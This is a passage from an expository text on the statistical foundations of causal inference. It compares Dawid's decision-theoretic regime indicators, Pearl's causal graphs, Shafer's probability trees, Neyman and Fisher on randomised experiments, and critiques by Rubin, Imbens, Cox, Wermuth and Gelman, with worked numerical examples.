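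Graphs are also more compact. With ten yes-or-no variables, an intervention can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible interventions, excluding the case where all ten are left alone. One causal graph and the observational distribution together determine the results of all of them if every variable is measured and positivity holds. The two-world method requires either writing out the equalities separately for each intervention or adopting a general rule for generating them, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues give Pearl's rule.

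The joint model has the advantage when a problem doesn't fit a graph well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a casino game in which a player rolls a die and draws that many cards, so the number of variables depends on chance. An analyst can describe the game and answer "Would I have won if I had rolled a six?" with a short computer program, whereas a graph would need a node for every card that might be drawn. The joint model also makes it easy to combine a survey with a randomized trial, since both datasets provide information about the same parameters. With trial data, the analyst can test the equalities between the two regimes instead of relying on causal judgment alone.

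## Dawid's and Shafer's accounts of cause within probability theory

The two-world model in the aspirin example gets its causal content from equalities between regimes, such as P\*(Z) = P(Z). The statistician Philip Dawid has built a general theory of causal inference on such equalities, without using the do-operator or potential outcomes. Glenn Shafer, who works on the foundations of probability, instead builds the order of events into the probability model.

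Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes most of what researchers call causal inference as "assisted decision making". For example, someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins needs a probability distribution for the length of the headache under each choice, and a way of ranking the two distributions. Dawid calls the distributions hypothetical because each depends on a choice the person has not yet made. The task of causal inference is to learn these distributions from data on other people, who usually chose their own treatment.

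### A variable for the regime

Dawid writes T for the treatment and Y for the outcome, and adds a *regime indicator* F_T with three values. F_T = 1 means that someone gives the treatment, F_T = 0 means that someone withholds it, and F_T = ∅ means that nobody interferes. The indicator has no probability distribution of its own but, like a parameter, labels the members of a family of distributions.

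Causal assumptions then become statements of independence that involve F_T. With ⫫ for "is independent of", the simplest is

Y ⫫ F_T | T.

This means that people with a given treatment have the same distribution of outcomes however they came to have it. Dawid calls such statements *extended conditional independence*, because ordinary independence applies only to random variables. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) makes the idea precise by requiring that, for any function of Y, a single function of T give its conditional expectation in every regime. Nobody has T = 1 when F_T = 0, so the definition places no constraint on that case. If the only regimes were F_T = 1 and F_T = 0, the statement would be trivially true, since T would reveal the regime, but it has content because it also compares them with undisturbed observation.

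The table of 1,000 people shows what the indicator adds, even if we ignore Z. The recovery rate was 58% among the treated, 72% among the untreated and 65% overall. Two graphs fit these figures.

In the graph F_T → T → Y, the treatment affects recovery and nothing confounds the two. The graph implies Y ⫫ F_T | T, so the recovery rate observed with each treatment is the same as the rate when an intervention sets that treatment.

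In the graph F_T → T ← Y, recovery affects treatment. Suppose Y records whether a patient recovered in the first week, and in the second week doctors treat 60% of those still ill and 45% of those already well. The graph implies Y ⫫ F_T, so the recovery rate is 65% however treatment is assigned.

| Graph | Assumption | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
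| F_T → T → Y | Y ⫫ F_T given T | 58% | 72% |
| F_T → T ← Y | Y ⫫ F_T | 65% | 65% |

Without F_T, the graphs reduce to T → Y and T ← Y, which observational data cannot distinguish. With F_T, the graphs make different predictions that a trial could check. If confounding is possible, the analyst adds an arrow from F_T to Y in the first graph, which then places no restriction on how the regimes are related. Dawid's overview, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), accordingly treats "no confounding" as a relationship between regimes.

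### Reasons for believing the independence

To justify Y ⫫ F_T | T, Dawid introduces a further variable, T\*, for the treatment a person would get if nobody interfered. Under observation T equals T\*, but an intervention can separate them. The argument has three steps:

1. P(Y | T = 1, F_T = ∅) = P(Y | T\* = 1, F_T = 1). People who were going to take the treatment anyway have the same outcomes if someone gives it to them. Dawid calls this distributional consistency.
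2. P(Y | T\* = 1, F_T = 1) = P(Y | F_T = 1). Once everyone gets the treatment, knowing who was going to take it does not help to predict the outcome. This is *ignorability*.
3. P(Y | F_T = 1) = P(Y | T = 1, F_T = 1), because everyone has T = 1 in this regime.

Ignorability is the step most likely to fail. In Dawid's example, evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and people take aspirin mostly for the evening ones. Suppose half of all headaches start in the evening. Evening headaches last four hours untreated and three with aspirin, while morning headaches last two hours untreated and one with aspirin. People take aspirin for 80% of evening headaches and 20% of morning ones. The treated headaches then last 2.6 hours on average and the untreated ones 2.4, even though aspirin shortens every headache by an hour. If everyone took aspirin, the headaches people had meant to treat would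 last 2.6 hours on average and the others 1.4, so T\* would still help predict Y.

Observational data can't reveal this failure, because everyone in them who took aspirin was already going to take it. The most convincing reason to accept ignorability is that a randomizing device decided who got the treatment. Without randomization, the analyst can look for a variable X, here the time of day, that accounts for the difference. The assumptions are then X ⫫ F_T and Y ⫫ F_T | (X, T), which together yield the adjustment formula. They are the two-world model's equalities P\*(Z) = P(Z) and P\*(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X, Z) in another notation.

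### Four conditions for an instrument

Dawid's main example with more variables concerns an instrument. Suppose a health service sends reminders about flu vaccination to people it picks at random. Z is whether a person got a reminder, X is whether they had the vaccine, Y is whether they caught flu, and U is their general state of health, which nobody recorded. Dawid's graph has the arrows Z → X, U → X, U → Y, X → Y and F_X → X, and expresses these four conditions:

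| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (Z, U) ⫫ F_X | Reminders and health have the same joint distribution whether or not anyone intervenes on vaccination. |
| U ⫫ Z given F_X | In every regime, reminders are unrelated to health. |
| Y ⫫ Z given (X, U, F_X) | In every regime, a reminder tells us nothing more about flu once we know a person's vaccination and health. |
| Y ⫫ F_X given (X, U) | For people of given health, vaccination goes with the same risk of flu whether they chose it or someone imposed it. |

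The usual assumptions about an instrument are that U ⫫ Z and Y ⫫ Z given (X, U) in the observational regime. Predicting the result of an intervention also requires the two conditions that relate this regime to the interventional ones, (Z, U) ⫫ F_X and Y ⫫ F_X given (X, U).

Dawid insists that the graph means only the four conditions. The arrow Z → X does not imply that Z affects X, because Z has no regime indicator and the conditions would also hold if Z and X merely shared a cause. This reading is useful in genetics, where a marker can serve as an instrument because people inherit it together with a gene that affects X. Pearl's graphs are equivalent to graphs with an indicator for every variable, so analysts who use them make claims about interventions they may not care about.

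The indicators also simplify the do-calculus. Replacing an action on Z with an observation of Z requires Y ⫫ F_Z given Z and the other observed variables. Dropping the action requires the same independence without conditioning on Z. Both conditions are ordinary d-separations in the graph with F_Z → Z added, so Pearl's awkward clause about which arrows to delete is unnecessary.

### Pearl's charge and Dawid's reply

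In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) grants that the indicator F_X gives Dawid everything the do-calculus can do, but denies that this avoids causal language. He drops the instrument and keeps X, Y and U, with the arrows X → Y, U → X and U → Y. Reversing all three arrows gives a graph that fits the same observational distributions, since neither graph implies any independence. But adding F_X → X to the original graph makes F_X independent of U, whereas adding it to the reversed graph makes F_X independent of Y. Pearl concludes that an analyst can't place the indicator correctly without starting from a causal graph.

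Pearl himself used such an indicator in the early 1990s, when statisticians were suspicious of causal notions, but soon dropped it. He argues that if the graph already contains the causal information without the extra nodes, adding them only clutters it.

Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, a reply published two months later under the same main title, denies ever adding indicators to a purely observational graph. He says they are there from the outset, and an analyst who means F_T → T → Y will not write F_T → T ← Y just because the two look equivalent without F_T. In his view, Pearl instead starts from a stripped-down version of this graph that leaves the indicators implicit, so its causal assumptions are in danger of going unexamined.

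Dawid's reply answers the charge as Pearl worded it, but the causal judgments still have to come from outside the data, which Dawid never denied. Pearl complains that every decision variable in the graph needs such a judgment. Dawid agrees, and says that Pearl's own graphs need the same judgments.

Pearl also complains that Dawid's notation is hard to check. After 37 years of working with it, he still can't look at the four conditions and be sure that no symbol is missing. The worry is reasonable, because if U is left out of "Y ⫫ F_X given (X, U)", the condition becomes "Y ⫫ F_X given X", which means that there is no confounding. Few readers would notice the missing symbol, but most would notice a missing arrow from U in a graph. This is a reason to draw Dawid's conditions as a graph, as Dawid himself does, but not an objection to the indicators.

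### Listening and the moon

The two disagree more seriously about what an arrow means. Pearl thinks people store causal knowledge as a record of "who listens to whom", and that judgments about interventions come from this record. Anyone who dislikes the metaphor can ask instead what the sources of variation in Y are, or whether Y is a function of X and other things. These questions also apply to causes nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes tides without imagining someone moving the moon.

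Dawid finds Pearl's term "listening" obscure and does not see how replacing the word with a function makes the idea clearer. His own theory concerns what happens when an agent intervenes, but he does not claim that this is the only legitimate meaning of causality. For the moon, where no agent can intervene, he suggests looking for relationships that stay the same across regimes of any kind, such as different cities or hospitals. Newton's laws, for example, apply to the moon, the tides and a falling apple.

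One of Dawid's examples is a medical test whose error rates are the same wherever doctors use it. Suppose it detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, 15% of those who test positive have it. Where 10% have the disease, the figure is 67%. The probability of the disease given a result therefore varies between hospitals, even though the probability of a result given the disease stays the same. If F labels the hospital, the data fit F → disease → result and rule out F → result → disease. Invariance can thus determine an arrow's direction without anyone intervening on the disease. This fails if every hospital has the same share of sick patients, and in the moon example there are few regimes to compare. Pearl's functions have a similar difficulty, because many of them can be rearranged to run the other way, like the equation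 for disease and symptom.

### Counterfactuals

Pearl arranges causal questions on a "ladder", with association on the first rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. Pearl says Dawid's approach stops at the second rung. It cannot express, for instance, the probability that a drug caused a particular patient's death, and it excludes much of the analysis of how an effect divides between direct and indirect paths.

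Dawid accepts the boundary but doubts that structural models give trustworthy answers beyond it. He asks why the unobserved terms, and only those, should stay the same in the imagined world, and says that nobody checks whether the world behaves this way. He also finds the answers ambiguous. Models that agree about every experiment can disagree about an individual, as the two versions of the aspirin model did about the friend's headache, and choosing between such models would be arbitrary.

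If only the eventual outcome matters, as Dawid assumes, someone deciding what to do next needs only the hypothetical distributions, not the answer to a counterfactual question. That assumption might fail for personalized treatment decisions, which are on Pearl's list of excluded topics. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died, even if the overall chance of survival is the same. That preference depends on both potential outcomes of one patient, so no distribution for a single outcome can capture it. Courts ask counterfactual questions as well. In a later article, *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2024), Dawid concedes that potential outcomes "seem unavoidable" for questions of this kind, but calls them totally inessential for predicting the results of interventions.

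### Single-world intervention graphs

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, take a position between Dawid and Pearl. They use potential outcomes, but make assumptions about only one imagined world at a time. They construct a *single-world intervention graph* from an ordinary causal graph by splitting the treatment node in two. One half, the treatment the person would naturally get, keeps the incoming arrows, and the other half, the imposed value t, keeps the outgoing arrows. Variables affected by the treatment become potential outcomes.

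In the drug example, where Z is sex, splitting the treatment T leaves the arrows Z → T, Z → Y(t) and t → Y(t). The only path between T and Y(t) runs through Z, so d-separation gives Y(t) ⫫ T | Z. Users of potential outcomes normally state this assumption without a graph.

Richardson and Robins show that their graphs correspond closely to Dawid's. Their natural treatment is his T\*, their imposed value is his F_T = t, and their distribution of Y(t) is his distribution of Y when F_T = t. Dawid agrees that the differences are few and mostly unimportant.

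Their objection to Pearl concerns the independence of the unobserved terms in a structural causal model. If nothing confounds a treatment T and an outcome Y, independent terms make T independent of the pair Y(0) and Y(1), the outcomes without and with treatment, taken together. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires only that T be independent of each outcome separately. Suppose that, among patients who would choose a drug, half will recover with or without it and half will not recover either way. Among patients who would refuse it, half will recover only with the drug and half only without it. In both groups, 50% would recover with the drug and 50% without it, so the weaker assumption is true and comparing treated with untreated patients gives the correct average effect. The stronger assumption is false because the two groups have different pairs of outcomes. A trial that recorded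 what each patient would have chosen and then assigned the drug at random could test the weaker assumption. No trial could test the stronger one, because only one of each patient's two outcomes can be observed.

Richardson and Robins add that the number of such extra assumptions grows faster than exponentially, and that these assumptions appear to identify quantities that no randomized experiment on the observed variables could. For example, if Z in the table of 1,000 people is a complication of treatment, independent terms imply that 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% would recover if everyone got the treatment but kept the complication status they would have had without it. To check this, a researcher would have to see whether a patient developed the complication untreated, then go back in time and treat the same patient. Pearl regards the ability to answer such questions as an advantage of structural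 models, but this answer comes from an assumption that nobody can test.

Richardson and Robins also criticize Dawid for dropping T\* after using it to justify the graph. They imagine a supplement company whose customers have low cholesterol, perhaps because people who buy supplements live healthily anyway. The company hires a firm to run a trial and makes clear which result it wants. The firm rigs the measuring software until the trial results match the observational data. Y ⫫ F_T | T then holds, even though the supplement may do nothing. Had the firm recorded T\*, the data would show that people inclined to buy the supplement do better than others given the same treatment.

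Dawid replies that the states of F_T must stand for carefully described interventions. If F_T = 1 means "enter this firm's trial", the independence is true and correctly predicts the trial's result. A customer, however, wants to know what swallowing the supplement does to cholesterol, which requires a different F_T. Dawid is right about the notation, but the example also shows that two regimes can agree by coincidence, and an analyst who has considered T\* is better placed to notice this. Dawid did admit to a technical error, a fallacy about conditional independence that he had himself warned against in 1979.

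### Shafer's probability trees

Dawid represents a cause as a change of regime. In *The Art of Causal Conjecture*, Shafer (1996) represents a cause as a step in a probability tree, the branching diagram that Pascal and other pioneers of probability used for games of chance. Each node is a situation, and the branches leading from it show what may happen next. The tree shows how an observer's predictions change as events unfold. Shafer imagines an ideal observer, called Nature, who sees events in more detail than any actual witness and whose probabilities give the best possible predictions. Every step that changes Nature's probabilities is a cause of whatever it makes more or less likely.

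In *Causal Conjecture*, Shafer illustrates this with a probability tree for an invented smoker, Sally. Each choice in the tree has probability one half, and the percentages show her chance of eventually getting cancer.

- **Start:** 11.25%
  - **Smokes a cigarette:** 15%
    - **Crosses a busy street:** 17.5%
      - Smokes another: 20%
      - Does not: 15%
    - **Does not cross:** 12.5%
      - Smokes another: 15%
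      - Does not: 10%
  - **Does not smoke:** 7.5%
    - Hosts a barbecue: 10%
    - Does not: 5%

Time runs down the tree, so the order of events is part of the model. Let X be the total number of cigarettes. The expected value of X is 0.75 at the start and 1.5 after the first cigarette. The first cigarette raises the expected value by 0.75 and the chance of cancer by 3.75 percentage points, which is 5 points per expected cigarette. The ratio is the same for the other steps that change the expected value of X. Crossing the street raises the chance of cancer without changing the expected value of X.

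Shafer calls X a *linear sign* of cancer, meaning that whatever changes the expected value of X changes the expected value of cancer in a fixed proportion. A regression of cancer on cigarettes therefore has the same slope, 0.05, in every situation where both are still uncertain. Researchers don't see Nature's tree, but if they find the same slope in many different circumstances, they may conjecture that such a relation explains the constant slope. Shafer accepts that statistics alone cannot prove the conjecture.

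### What the graphs leave out

A causal graph of this example would have an arrow from cigarettes to cancer. Shafer considers it misleading to call X, the total number of cigarettes, a cause on that basis. A variable only reports how events turned out, and the total is not itself an event that acts on Sally. The causes are the particular steps, such as lighting the first cigarette, and the arrow leaves them out. The arrow also merges several relations that Shafer distinguishes. For example, if someone with one dollar decides to bet it on a fair coin, the decision changes the probabilities of their wealth, since both ruin and gain become possible, but leaves its expected value at one dollar. An arrow from the decision to wealth would not show that the probabilities change while the expected value stays the same.

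Trees also allow what happens next to depend on what has happened so far. Sally faces the street only if she has smoked, and the barbecue only if she hasn't. In a causal graph every variable needs a value in every case, so the analyst would have to invent a value for the barbecue on days when Sally smoked.

A tree need not have a probability on every branch. Shafer (2000), in *Nature's Possibilities and Expectations*, describes a boy at home who reads on 40% of afternoons and watches television on the rest. He may pump up his bicycle tire first, and this may happen with no stable frequency. The tree can show pumping the tire as a possibility and still give reading a probability of 40%. A causal graph that included pumping the tire would need a probability for it in its factorisation.

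This flexibility is a drawback when the question is about an intervention. Suppose that a single genetic event determines both how much Sally will smoke and her risk of cancer. With the gene, she will smoke two cigarettes and has a 20% chance of cancer. Without it, she will smoke none and has a 10% chance. If the gene is present half the time, X is again a linear sign of cancer with a slope of 0.05, even if the cigarettes are harmless. Taking them away would then not lower her risk, but the tree has no branch on which anyone takes them away.

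Shafer distinguishes a linear sign from the effect of an intervention, and the book treats randomized experiments in a separate chapter. In the preface, he credits Pearl and the statistician Paul Holland with persuading him to address intervention. To predict what would happen if someone took Sally's cigarettes away, an analyst has to add a branch for that action and decide which of the existing probabilities still apply there. Dawid writes this decision as an independence from F.

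## Replies from experimental design and applied statistics

Statisticians who design experiments routinely deal with interventions, because they decide which units get which treatment. Many of them think their field had a theory of causation decades before Pearl's work on causal graphs. It dates from the 1920s, when Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher worked out how to compare crops when soil varied from plot to plot.

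### Neyman's potential yields

Neyman's paper came out in Polish in 1923 and in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He gives every plot a potential yield for each crop variety, although a plot can grow only one variety at a time. He pictures one urn per variety, containing one ball for each plot, labeled with that plot's potential yield. When a ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others.

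Suppose a researcher fertilizes two of four plots, whose potential yields are as follows:

| Plot | Yield with fertilizer | Yield without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |

Nobody can see the whole table. If plots 1 and 2 get the fertilizer, the researcher sees 12 and 9 on those plots and 8 and 5 on the others, so the estimated effect is 10.5 − 6.5 = 4. The true effect is 2 on every plot. The other five ways of choosing two plots would have given 5, 2, 2, 0 and −1. The six estimates average 2, so the method is right on average if all six choices are equally likely.

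Neyman also worked out how much such estimates vary. With m plots in the field and K plots for each treatment, their variance is

(σ₁² + σ₀²)(m − K) / (K(m − 1)) + 2rσ₁σ₀ / (m − 1),

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the potential yields with and without fertilizer, and r is the correlation between a plot's two potential yields. Here both variances are 3.25 and r is 1, so the variance is 4.33.

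The researcher can't estimate r, because each plot shows only one of its two yields. If the yields with fertilizer had been 7, 10, 9 and 12, their mean and variance would be unchanged, but r would be −1 and all six choices of plots would give an estimate of exactly 2. Neyman advised taking r = 1, which can overstate the error but not understate it. r depends on both potential outcomes of the same plot, so it belongs on the top rung of Pearl's ladder.

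### Fisher's randomisation test

Neyman's urns were a mathematical model, and Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, point out that his paper lacked the essential element of physical randomisation. Fisher supplied it, and his *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956) describes a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so if she can't taste the difference, she has one chance in 70 of sorting them all correctly.

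The same reasoning works for the four plots. Fisher's *null hypothesis* would be that the fertilizer makes no difference to any plot. The yields of 12, 9, 8 and 5 would then have been the same whichever plots got it, so the researcher can calculate what every assignment would have shown:

| Plots fertilized | Difference in average yield |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the actual choice) | 10.5 − 6.5 = +4 |
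| 1 and 3 | 10 − 7 = +3 |
| 1 and 4 | 8.5 − 8.5 = 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 8.5 − 8.5 = 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| 3 and 4 | 6.5 − 10.5 = −4 |

Only one of the six differences is as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Counting equally large differences in the other direction raises the p-value to 2/6. With four plots, no result could give a p-value below 1/6. Fisher warned against experiments this small, and said that even three cups of tea of each kind would be useless to someone who ignores results with a probability as high as 1 in 20.

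The figure of 1/6 comes from physically choosing the plots by chance. The researcher doesn't have to assume that yields follow a normal distribution or that the plots are a sample from some population, and doesn't need a list of the things that affect yields, which Fisher thought could never be complete. In his tea-tasting experiment, nobody can make the cups exactly alike in thickness, or the tea in temperature and strength. But if chance alone decides which cups get the milk first, the probability of a perfect score by luck is exactly 1 in 70, however much the cups differ.

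Fisher states the causal judgments in his argument in words, without a graph. If sugar were added to all the milk-first cups and no others, a woman who could taste only the sugar would separate the two kinds perfectly and have an even chance of labelling them correctly. Anything that happens to the cups after the random assignment must therefore be decided beforehand or randomised too, unless the treatment itself causes it.

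Pearl, in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, claims that a randomised trial "earns its legitimacy by mimicking the do-operator, not the other way around". Zhao's *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization* (2022) lists David Cox's three reasons for randomising: it avoids bias in a way that convinces the public, it gives a unified approach to analyzing many standard designs, and it provides a basis for exact tests. The do-operator accounts for the absence of bias but not for the exact test. If a researcher treats two of four plots chosen at random, the six possible assignments are equally likely, and the test uses their probabilities of 1/6 each. A researcher who simply picked plots 1 and 2 would also be setting the treatment from outside, but would have no such probabilities to use.

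### The dispute over randomised trials

Pearl was commenting on a paper by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argue that randomised trials deserve no special status. One of their reasons is that the groups in any single trial may differ by chance, which can put the estimate far from the truth. In the example of the four plots, the true effect was 2, but an unlucky draw would have given an estimate of 5 or −1.

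The medical statistician Stephen Senn has long answered such criticism by pointing out that a valid analysis does not need balanced groups, because the calculation of error already allows for chance imbalance. Senn is right. The researcher who found a difference of 4 also found a p-value of 1/6, which is a clear reason not to trust the 4. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who hosted the discussion on her blog, sides with Senn. She holds that randomisation serves to create and control a probabilistic connection between the data and the claims of interest.

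Deaton and Cartwright's other reason is that a trial's result may not apply to different people in different conditions, as in Greenland's example of selection into a trial. Mayo accepts this limitation but thinks it is extremely important to learn about causes, even if only in the people studied. Pearl welcomes the challenge to trials and adds that observational studies have the advantage of examining people in their "natural habitats". But he complains that Deaton and Cartwright recommend combining many sources of evidence without a formal method, when his own theory of "data fusion" uses causal diagrams to do this.

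One of Pearl's test problems concerns a trial whose participants had unusual values of a variable Z. A second, observational study covers the population of interest but records only Z and the treatment X. Suppose the trial's recovery rates for each combination of X and Z are those in the table of 1,000 people and also hold in the population. In that population, half the people get the treatment, and Z = 1 for 60% of the treated and 20% of the untreated. If Z is a characteristic that people had before treatment, adjusting for it still gives an effect of +0.10. If Z is a complication of the treatment and nothing confounds X and Z, the recovery rates are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66 with treatment and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72 without, so the effect is −0.06.

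Andrew Gelman objects to Pearl's suggestion that such problems once looked hopeless. He argues that statisticians already had reweighting and regression models with interactions. Those methods can do both calculations, but they don't show which one to use. Gelman agrees that combining data takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

### Did statistics neglect causation?

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie write that statistics "became a model-blind data reduction enterprise." Gelman replies in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* that statisticians use models all the time. He is right, but his point is about models in general, so it doesn't refute Pearl's charge, which is about causal models.

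The history of experiments is better evidence against Pearl's account. Fienberg and Tanur (1996) report that many people consider randomised experiments and random sampling, rather than theories of inference, the greatest achievements of Fisher and Neyman. Cox and Wermuth add that Udny Yule stressed the difference between correlation and causation in 1900, and that William Cochran called in 1965 for extending Sewall Wright's path diagrams to observational studies. Cochran had once asked Fisher how such studies could give more convincing causal answers, and Fisher replied, "Make your theories elaborate", which Cox and Wermuth take to include gathering evidence of different types. Greenland's own work also counts against Pearl's account. In 1986 he and James Robins used potential outcomes to analyse confounding, nine years before Pearl's paper on causal diagrams.

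Pearl bases the charge of delinquency partly on teaching. He says that the overwhelming majority of statistics textbooks have no index entry for "causal", and that most people with doctorates in statistics never took a class in causal reasoning. Greenland's complaint that statisticians have an excuse not to teach causal theory supports him. Mayo sees no delinquency in this, because statisticians also help particle physicists without reducing particle physics to probability distributions. Pearl answers that statisticians have always claimed authority over causal questions. For example, when admission figures at Berkeley seemed to show sex discrimination, the dean called in a statistician, Peter Bickel.

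Even Fisher would have benefited from a formal language for causes when he worked outside the design of experiments. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) repeats Donald Rubin's account of Fisher once adjusting for an intermediate outcome when estimating a treatment's effect. Pearl's history is unfair to the people who developed experimental design, but he has a good case about textbooks and about observational studies before Rubin.

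### Rubin and Imbens on potential outcomes

When Rubin extended Neyman's notation to observational studies in 1974, he kept the experiment as the model. The central idea is the *assignment mechanism*, the process that determined who got which treatment. The researcher knows this process in a randomised trial, but in an observational study looks for pre-treatment characteristics that make the assignment as good as random among people who share them.

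In 1983 Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum proved that researchers can replace all these characteristics with a single number, the *propensity score*, which is the probability of treatment given the characteristics. In the table of 1,000 people the score is 0.8 when Z = 1 and 0.2 when Z = 0, and adjusting for it gives +0.10, the same as adjusting for Z. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, complains that researchers have mistaken the score for a tool that reduces confounding. If Z is a collider that arose before treatment, the true effect is −0.14, but adjusting for the propensity score still gives +0.10. Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem is correct, but it applies only once the researcher has chosen the right characteristics.

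Rubin sees little value in graphs. In 1995 he and the economist Guido Imbens warned that graphs could give researchers false confidence, and they wrote in their 2015 textbook that they had not found them helpful for causal inference. Imbens is more favorable to graphs in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). He recommends Pearl's books to anyone doing empirical social science and regards the two approaches as complementary, but argues that potential outcomes suit economists better.

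One reason is that economists rely on assumptions that arrows can't show. The health service that sends vaccination reminders to people picked at random is again an example. Say 50% of those reminded get vaccinated and 9% catch flu, while 30% of the others get vaccinated and 10% catch flu. If a reminder affects flu only through vaccination and never puts anyone off the vaccine, then the reminders changed the behavior of 20% of people, and the whole one-point drop in flu must come from them. The vaccine lowered this group's risk by 0.01/0.20, or five percentage points. Imbens and Joshua Angrist named this quantity the *local average treatment effect* in 1994. If reminders did put some people off, the one-point drop would combine the benefit to one group with the harm to another, and this calculation would be wrong.

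The assumption that a reminder puts nobody off vaccination is X(1) ≥ X(0) for every person, where X(1) and X(0) are whether they get vaccinated with and without a reminder. Pearl replies that his approach expresses it by the same inequality. A structural causal model can include that inequality, but the arrows in its graph can't express it, just as they can't express the earlier assumption that a drug never prevents a recovery. Imbens is therefore right that the result doesn't come from the graph. Pearl has a better answer to Imbens's claim that potential outcomes deal well with effects that vary from person to person, since structural models that don't fix the form of their equations allow such effects from the start.

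Imbens also likes to ask how one would manipulate a cause. Diet, exercise and surgery all reduce obesity and may affect mortality differently, so he doesn't know what do(obesity = x) means. In a 1995 course he taught with Rubin, the class discussed the "causal effect of child poverty" and decided it would be better to ask how extra money affects poor families. The discussion led to a study of lottery winners.

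Pearl defines do(obesity = x) as a "virtual intervention" that sets obesity and leaves everything else alone. He says economists of the 1940s would happily have written earthquake damage as a function of the earthquake's intensity, while users of potential outcomes would spend weeks debating whether anyone can assign an earthquake. The earthquake is a fair example, because engineers need to know how damage depends on intensity even though nobody controls it. But it doesn't help with obesity, because a doctor has to specify how to lose the weight. The disagreement isn't really about graphs, since Imbens notes that Richardson and Robins also use them but differ from Pearl on this.

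### The shortage of real examples

Imbens's most damaging criticism is that Pearl's books contain no substantive empirical applications, so the graphs can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems". Economists adopted the few research designs they understand well, such as comparing people just above and just below a cutoff for some benefit, after seeing detailed examples. Imbens knows of no application in economics that explicitly uses the front-door formula, although Pearl and Mackenzie suggest the formula may come to rival randomised trials. A study of a job training program is sometimes used as an example, but it states that the assumptions don't hold there.

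Pearl concedes "much truth" in this. He blames the warnings against graphs that economists received in the 1990s, and says that epidemiologists, who were not put off, have made causal diagrams a second language. He also argues that economists using the standard designs need graphs more than they realize, because most instruments are valid only after adjusting for other variables, and good adjustments are hard to tell from bad ones without a diagram. He is right, as the colliders in earlier examples show. But the popularity of diagrams in epidemiology is evidence that researchers find them useful, not that diagrams make their answers more accurate. In *Pearl before economists*, the economist Huntington-Klein (2022) sees the most promise for economists in uses that need only the diagrams.

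### Cox and Wermuth's three notions of cause

Cox and Wermuth think that people use the word "cause" in at least three ways:

- **Zero-level causality** is an association, with a clear order from cause to response, that remains after conditioning on every "allowable" alternative explanation.
- **First-level causality** compares what would happen to the same individuals under different interventions.
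- **Second-level causality** explains how the effect comes about, usually by combining evidence of several kinds.

For smoking, a zero-level claim is that smokers get more lung cancer than non-smokers of the same age and occupation. The first-level claim is that smokers would get less lung cancer if they had not smoked. A second-level claim describes what the smoke does to the lungs.

Pearl's theory is mainly about the first level, but even the zero level depends on causal knowledge. In a study of a heart treatment, Cox and Wermuth would not condition on blood pressure three months after the treatment began, since the treatment may have changed it. They find this kind of mistake in a study of whether having a mobile phone in the vehicle made car accidents in Oklahoma more likely to be fatal. The analysis adjusted for whether the vehicle ended up on the wrong side of the road, which may be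 one way phones lead to deaths. Pearl's back-door criterion also forbids this adjustment.

Cox and Wermuth accept Pearl's distinction between conditioning and intervening, but they object to averaging an effect over background characteristics. A blood-thinning drug can save a stroke patient who has a blocked vessel and kill one who has a burst vessel. If half the patients are of each type, and the drug raises survival by 20 percentage points in one group and lowers it by 20 in the other, P(y | do(x)) shows no effect. This is a good reason to report the groups separately, but not to reject Pearl's notation, in which P(y | do(x), z) gives the result for each group z.

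Cox and Wermuth's example of sodium and potassium in the blood is harder to handle with a causal graph. If someone changed a patient's sodium level, potassium might stay the same, change as it usually does with sodium, or respond in a new way. Cox and Wermuth join such variables with a plain line when they don't want to commit to a direction. To predict the effect of changing sodium, an analyst must still decide what potassium would do, and Cox and Wermuth suggest collecting special data to find out.

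Cox and Wermuth are most cautious about observational studies, where the greatest danger is usually an unmeasured confounder. They call something a "potential cause" until the evidence against other explanations is convincing, so that associations don't become causal "merely by naming them so". They differ from Pearl mostly in emphasis, because they keep questioning whether the causal assumptions are true, while Pearl works out what follows if they are.

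### Gelman and Pearl in 2019

Gelman's review of *The Book of Why* started an argument on his blog, much of which appears in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* (Pearl, 2019). Gelman had asked Pearl to recognize that statistical tools such as hierarchical regression solve real causal problems. Pearl refused on the grounds that those tools cannot represent causal assumptions. Gelman replied that they agreed, and that causal inference requires both assumptions about causal structure and models of data and measurement. In his view, the statistics curriculum spends far more time on the models, Pearl concentrates on the assumptions, and Gelman and colleagues such as Imbens and Rubin do both.

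Pearl then split (a) into stating the assumptions and using them for identification. He thinks many users of potential outcomes skip identification by assuming that treatment is as good as random within groups. He challenged Gelman's readers to solve a toy problem without a graph. They had to find the effect of education on salary, given that education affects salary only through skill.

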